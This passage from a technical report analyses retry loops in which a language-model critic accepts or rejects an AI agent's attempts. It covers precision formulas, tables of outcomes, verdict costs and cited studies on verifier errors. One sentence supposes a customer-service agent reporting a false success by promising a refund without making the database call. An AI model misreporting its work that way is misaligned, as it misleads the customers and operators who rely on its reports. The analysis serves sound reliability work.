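It rejects all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *A*)^*k*, so the loop ends in an acceptance with probability 1 − (1 − *A*)^*k*. The share of acceptances that are correct is *p*(1 − *r*)/*A*, which is the precision formula from the start of the report. Therefore:

accepted and correct = [*p*(1 − *r*)/*A*] × [1 − (1 − *A*)^*k*]

accepted and wrong = [(1 − *p*)*f*/*A*] × [1 − (1 − *A*)^*k*]

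The loop reaches round *j* only if the critic has rejected the previous *j* − 1 attempts, which has probability (1 − *A*)^(*j* − 1). Adding these probabilities for all *k* rounds gives the expected number of attempts:

1 + (1 − *A*) + … + (1 − *A*)^(*k* − 1) = [1 − (1 − *A*)^*k*] / *A*

With *p* = 0.4, *r* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1, as in the earlier example, *A* is 0.34. The table gives the results of up to four rounds for this critic and three better ones.

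| Critic | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Nothing accepted | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 30%, *f* = 10% | 66.7% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 2.4 |
| *r* = 0%, *f* = 10% | 79.6% | 11.9% | 8.5% | 2.0 |
| *r* = 30%, *f* = 0% | 73.1% | 0% | 26.9% | 2.6 |
| Perfect checker | 87.0% | 0% | 13.0% | 2.2 |

More attempts can make up for false rejections but not for false acceptances. With eight rounds instead of four, the critic that only makes false rejections would reach 93% correct. The critic that makes both kinds of error would reach 79% correct, with 17% wrong, and could not exceed 82% correct with any number of rounds.

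If an attempt costs 50 cents and a verdict 4 cents, the average task with the first critic costs $1.29 instead of $0.50. Verdicts account for 10 of the extra 79 cents, and additional attempts account for the other 69.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same formula for systems that generate several answers and submit one that a verifier accepts. Iyengar also tests a verifier without retries. A software-repair agent completed 32.5% of its tasks in a single attempt, but only 25.1% when a model-based verifier withheld the patches it rejected, because some of those patches were good and the agent couldn't try again. Using a verifier this way may still be worthwhile if a wrong patch does real harm, but it can't raise the number of tasks completed.

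### Impossible tasks and repeated chances

The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard, so the precision of the accepted work is 82% in every round. Real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is still 40%, and the critic's error rates stay the same.

| After round | Precision of that round's acceptances | Precision of all acceptances so far | Tasks accepted and correct | Tasks accepted and wrong |
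|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | 71% | 78% | 40% | 11% |
| 3 | 54% | 75% | 45% | 15% |
| 4 | 36% | 71% | 47% | 19% |

Easy tasks leave the loop early, while impossible ones are retried, and the critic has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting each attempt. By the fourth round, most new acceptances are wrong. With unlimited retries, the critic would eventually accept every impossible task, and precision would fall to 48%.

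Each rejection also makes it more likely that the agent can't do the task, and after three rejections the chance is 91%. If a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after three rounds, because the fourth adds 2 points of correct work and almost 4 of wrong work. If a wrong result does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the limit should be two rounds. If it does five times as much, the agent shouldn't run with this critic at all.

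Real tasks do vary this much in difficulty. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem, Iyengar calculates that ten attempts would solve 61%. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

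The fall in precision depends on the critic's errors being independent from one attempt to the next. Suppose instead that it always accepts the agent's work on 10% of the impossible tasks and never on the rest. Its false acceptance rate on impossible tasks is still 10%, but retries add no false acceptances. Precision after four rounds would then be 88%, higher than after one. Critics probably fall between these cases, since they accept some wrong results consistently and others by chance.

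Evidence from mathematics fits the pessimistic case better. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a human review of solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. On problems where two attempts produced both an accepted and a rejected solution, the reviewers judged 28% of the accepted ones wrong. The share was 35% where it took three or four attempts and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language models that judged the same solutions also found more errors on the harder problems, but the highest share was only 24% for one model and 13% for the other.

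These problems differ in difficulty as well as in the number of attempts, so the figures don't isolate the effect of retrying. This matters less to a developer, because a retry loop makes its extra attempts on exactly these problems.

### What resampling experiments found

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested how far a weak model can get by writing programs until one passes the tests. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier, and much larger test suites to check which programs were actually correct.

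Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, even unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, because retries cannot raise an agent's success rate above the precision of its accepted work. If a weak agent's precision is 82%, a stronger agent that succeeds 85% of the time on its first attempt does better than the weak agent can with any number of retries.

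Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed. Even when the attempts themselves carried no penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so a developer may gain more from fixing a few weak checks than from improving the average check.

When Iyengar repeated part of this work on HumanEval, the original tests passed about 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The stronger model's mistakes are probably subtler. This need not contradict the earlier work, because the stronger model makes so few mistakes that its accepted programs can still be more reliable. Suppose the weak model is right 5% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests never reject a correct program. At these false acceptance rates, 78%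 of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. A developer who upgrades an agent should therefore measure the critic's error rates again, as Li's results for web agents also suggest.

On hard workloads, it is especially important that the critic rarely accepts wrong answers. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) simulated verifier errors on problems that small models solved 1% to 9% of the time, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. A 5% false acceptance rate was enough for most of the hopeless problems to end with an accepted wrong answer. This matches the retry model, which gives a 56% chance of at least one false acceptance in 16 attempts. A 20% false rejection rate did little harm.

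Bae mainly proposes spending fewer attempts on problems that look hopeless. With a perfect verifier, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved by a very small model, Pythia-1.4B, from 14% to about 27% on the same budget. But identifying the hopeless problems required a related model's past results on them. Without such results, no method did better than giving each unsolved problem another attempt in turn.

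*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also finds that the result depends on the model's ability and the verifier's errors together. A developer therefore can't determine how many retries are worthwhile from the verifier's accuracy alone.

Some systems generate a fixed number of attempts and submit the one with the highest score. Their accuracy is then limited by the critic's precision among its top scores, which may be higher or lower than its average precision. On 500 competition mathematics problems, one combined score chose correct answers 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for judges that only accept or reject. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same score reached about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge. Iyengar suggests comparing such methods on a small labelled sample before choosing one.

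### Training on accepted attempts

When a developer trains an agent on the attempts a critic accepts, the training data includes the attempts it wrongly accepts. Retries increase the share of these errors on hard tasks. In the example with impossible tasks, 18% of the accepted attempts are wrong after one round and 29% after four.

Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of solutions, one accepted and one rejected. They obtained 5,246 pairs with two attempts per problem and 16,241 with 16 attempts. The extra pairs did not improve the average score on five mathematics benchmarks, which was 21.7% after training on the smaller set and 20.7% after training on the larger one. False acceptances may explain some of this, but rare correct solutions can also be hard to learn from because they differ so much from what the model normally writes.

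Their alternative stops after two attempts. If both fail, the model receives the correct answer and rewrites one of its failed solutions. A second check removes the final answer and tests whether the model can still reach it from the remaining steps. The method produced 6,197 pairs and a score of 22.2%, slightly higher than two attempts alone, and used about a fifth of the compute of 16 attempts. It requires the developer to have the correct answers already, and most agent tasks don't come with them.

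In reinforcement learning, developers often drop tasks on which every attempt fails, because such tasks don't show the agent what to do differently. If a critic accepts 10% of failures, an impossible task has an 81% chance of at least one acceptance in 16 attempts. The task would then usually stay in the training set, and the agent would learn to imitate only failures that the critic had accepted on that task.

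Labels from real attempts can improve a critic before it is used to train a robot. In *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a robot practises in videos generated by a model of its surroundings, and a small vision-language critic picks out the successes. The original critic was not accurate enough, so Guo and colleagues first trained it on real attempts labelled by people. The developer can also raise the confidence the critic needs to accept an attempt. Adding the selected videos to the real successes raised the robot's success rate by 11.6 points, though the study doesn't show how much of that depended on the better critic.

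### When a hand-coded checker pays for itself

A hand-coded checker costs money to write but almost nothing to run, while a critic costs money on every run. If writing the checker costs *W* and each of the critic's verdicts costs *c*, the checker becomes cheaper after *W*/*c* runs of the same task.

We assume that a programmer costs $100 an hour and needs an hour to write and test a checker, and that a language model could do the same for $2. The verdict prices below are the 2026 list prices from OSReward for judging a recorded run.

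| Critic | Price of a verdict | Runs to recover $100 | Runs to recover $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 cents | 1,250 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 cents | 2,500 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 cents | 50,000 | 1,000 |

Whether a language model judge is cheaper than hand-coded checkers depends on the number of runs per task. The training run that Sun and colleagues describe would need 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $2,050 with GPT-5.5 at 4 cents each. That would pay for 20 hand-coded checkers at $100 each. A developer who trains on 10 tasks should therefore write the checkers, but one who trains on 1,000 different tasks would spend $100,000 on them.

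Errors can change the break-even point more than prices do. At the error rates in the earlier example, 6% of all runs are failures that the critic accepts. If each one costs the developer $5 to fix, they add an average of 30 cents to the cost of a run. The $100 checker then pays for itself against GPT-5.5 after about 290 runs instead of 2,500, provided it never accepts a failed run. If it does accept some, their average cost per run must be subtracted from the 30 cents.

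A critic may also have a large initial cost, as the Universal Verifier did. Suppose its prompts take three weeks of work, or $12,000 at the same hourly rate, and each task will run 100 times at 4 cents a verdict. The critic saves $96 per task compared with a hand-coded checker, so it breaks even at 125 tasks. Both also have maintenance costs, since a change to a website can break a checker and a new agent can make a critic's measured error rates obsolete.

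### Spending less on checks

A developer can run a cheap check first and send only the attempts it accepts to a more expensive one. On OSReward, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 97% of successes and 20% of failures. If 43% of attempts succeeded, it would pass about 53% of all attempts on to Claude Opus 4.8, and the average price of checking an attempt would fall from 8 cents to 4.4 cents. If only 10% succeeded and the error rates stayed the same, the price would fall to 2.4 cents.

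This arrangement can't accept more failures than Claude would alone, because Claude has to approve everything that passes. It may reject slightly more successes, up to 12% instead of 9%. The cheap check could also be a line of code that tests whether a file exists, or a trained classifier like Advani's, which takes about a millisecond.

A developer who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds can spend even less by checking a random sample. Judging 400 runs out of 10,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 would cost $32 instead of $800 and give the share of accepted runs to within about 5 percentage points. Sampling can't be used to decide when each agent should stop, because the other 9,600 runs would go unchecked. A larger sample doesn't remove the critic's bias, so people still need to label some of the runs.

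Smaller critics save money but can also help less. When Kang and colleagues replaced their GPT 5.4 critic with GPT 5.4-mini, the total cost fell by about 13%, roughly three quarters of what the critic had added, and the delay almost disappeared. But the smaller critic raised the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four trials by only 6 points, compared with 12 for the full-size critic.

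A critic also uses less compute if it returns only a score, without written reasoning. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) finds such critics more practical than ones that reason in text when the budget is realistic. But a retrying agent would have no critique to work from, so a score suits selection and training better than retries.

Checks can also go where mistakes do the most damage. Ro and colleagues inserted faults into more than 100 workflows and measured how much each fault harmed the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most harm because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the next most. Steps that combined many earlier results were also vulnerable. Their system checks steps in that order until the budget runs out.

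The system also starts the next steps while the verifier is still working, and goes back if the verifier changes the result substantially. This cut running time by up to 48.7%. It doesn't make the check cheaper, and any work the system has to undo adds expense.

Kang and colleagues check only before a database change, which is sensible because the critic can still prevent a harmful one. But a customer-service agent can also report a false success by promising a refund without making a database call, and the critic never examines that case. A company would need another check on the closing message to catch it.

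Judging the same attempt repeatedly is often a poor use of money. Iyengar compared one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote among nine judge calls. The vote added 1 to 5 points on GPQA but made almost no difference on the 500 mathematics problems, where at least six of the eight available judges accepted the same third of the wrong answers.

Systems that always generate a fixed number of attempts can use less of their budget by stopping at the first accepted one. On a set of programming problems, this kept the success rate about the same and used 5% to 25% less of the budget. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. That worked because the tests rarely accepted a wrong program. With a critic that accepts 10% of failed attempts, much of the saved budget would go to repeated attempts at impossible tasks, giving each task more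 chances to be wrongly accepted.
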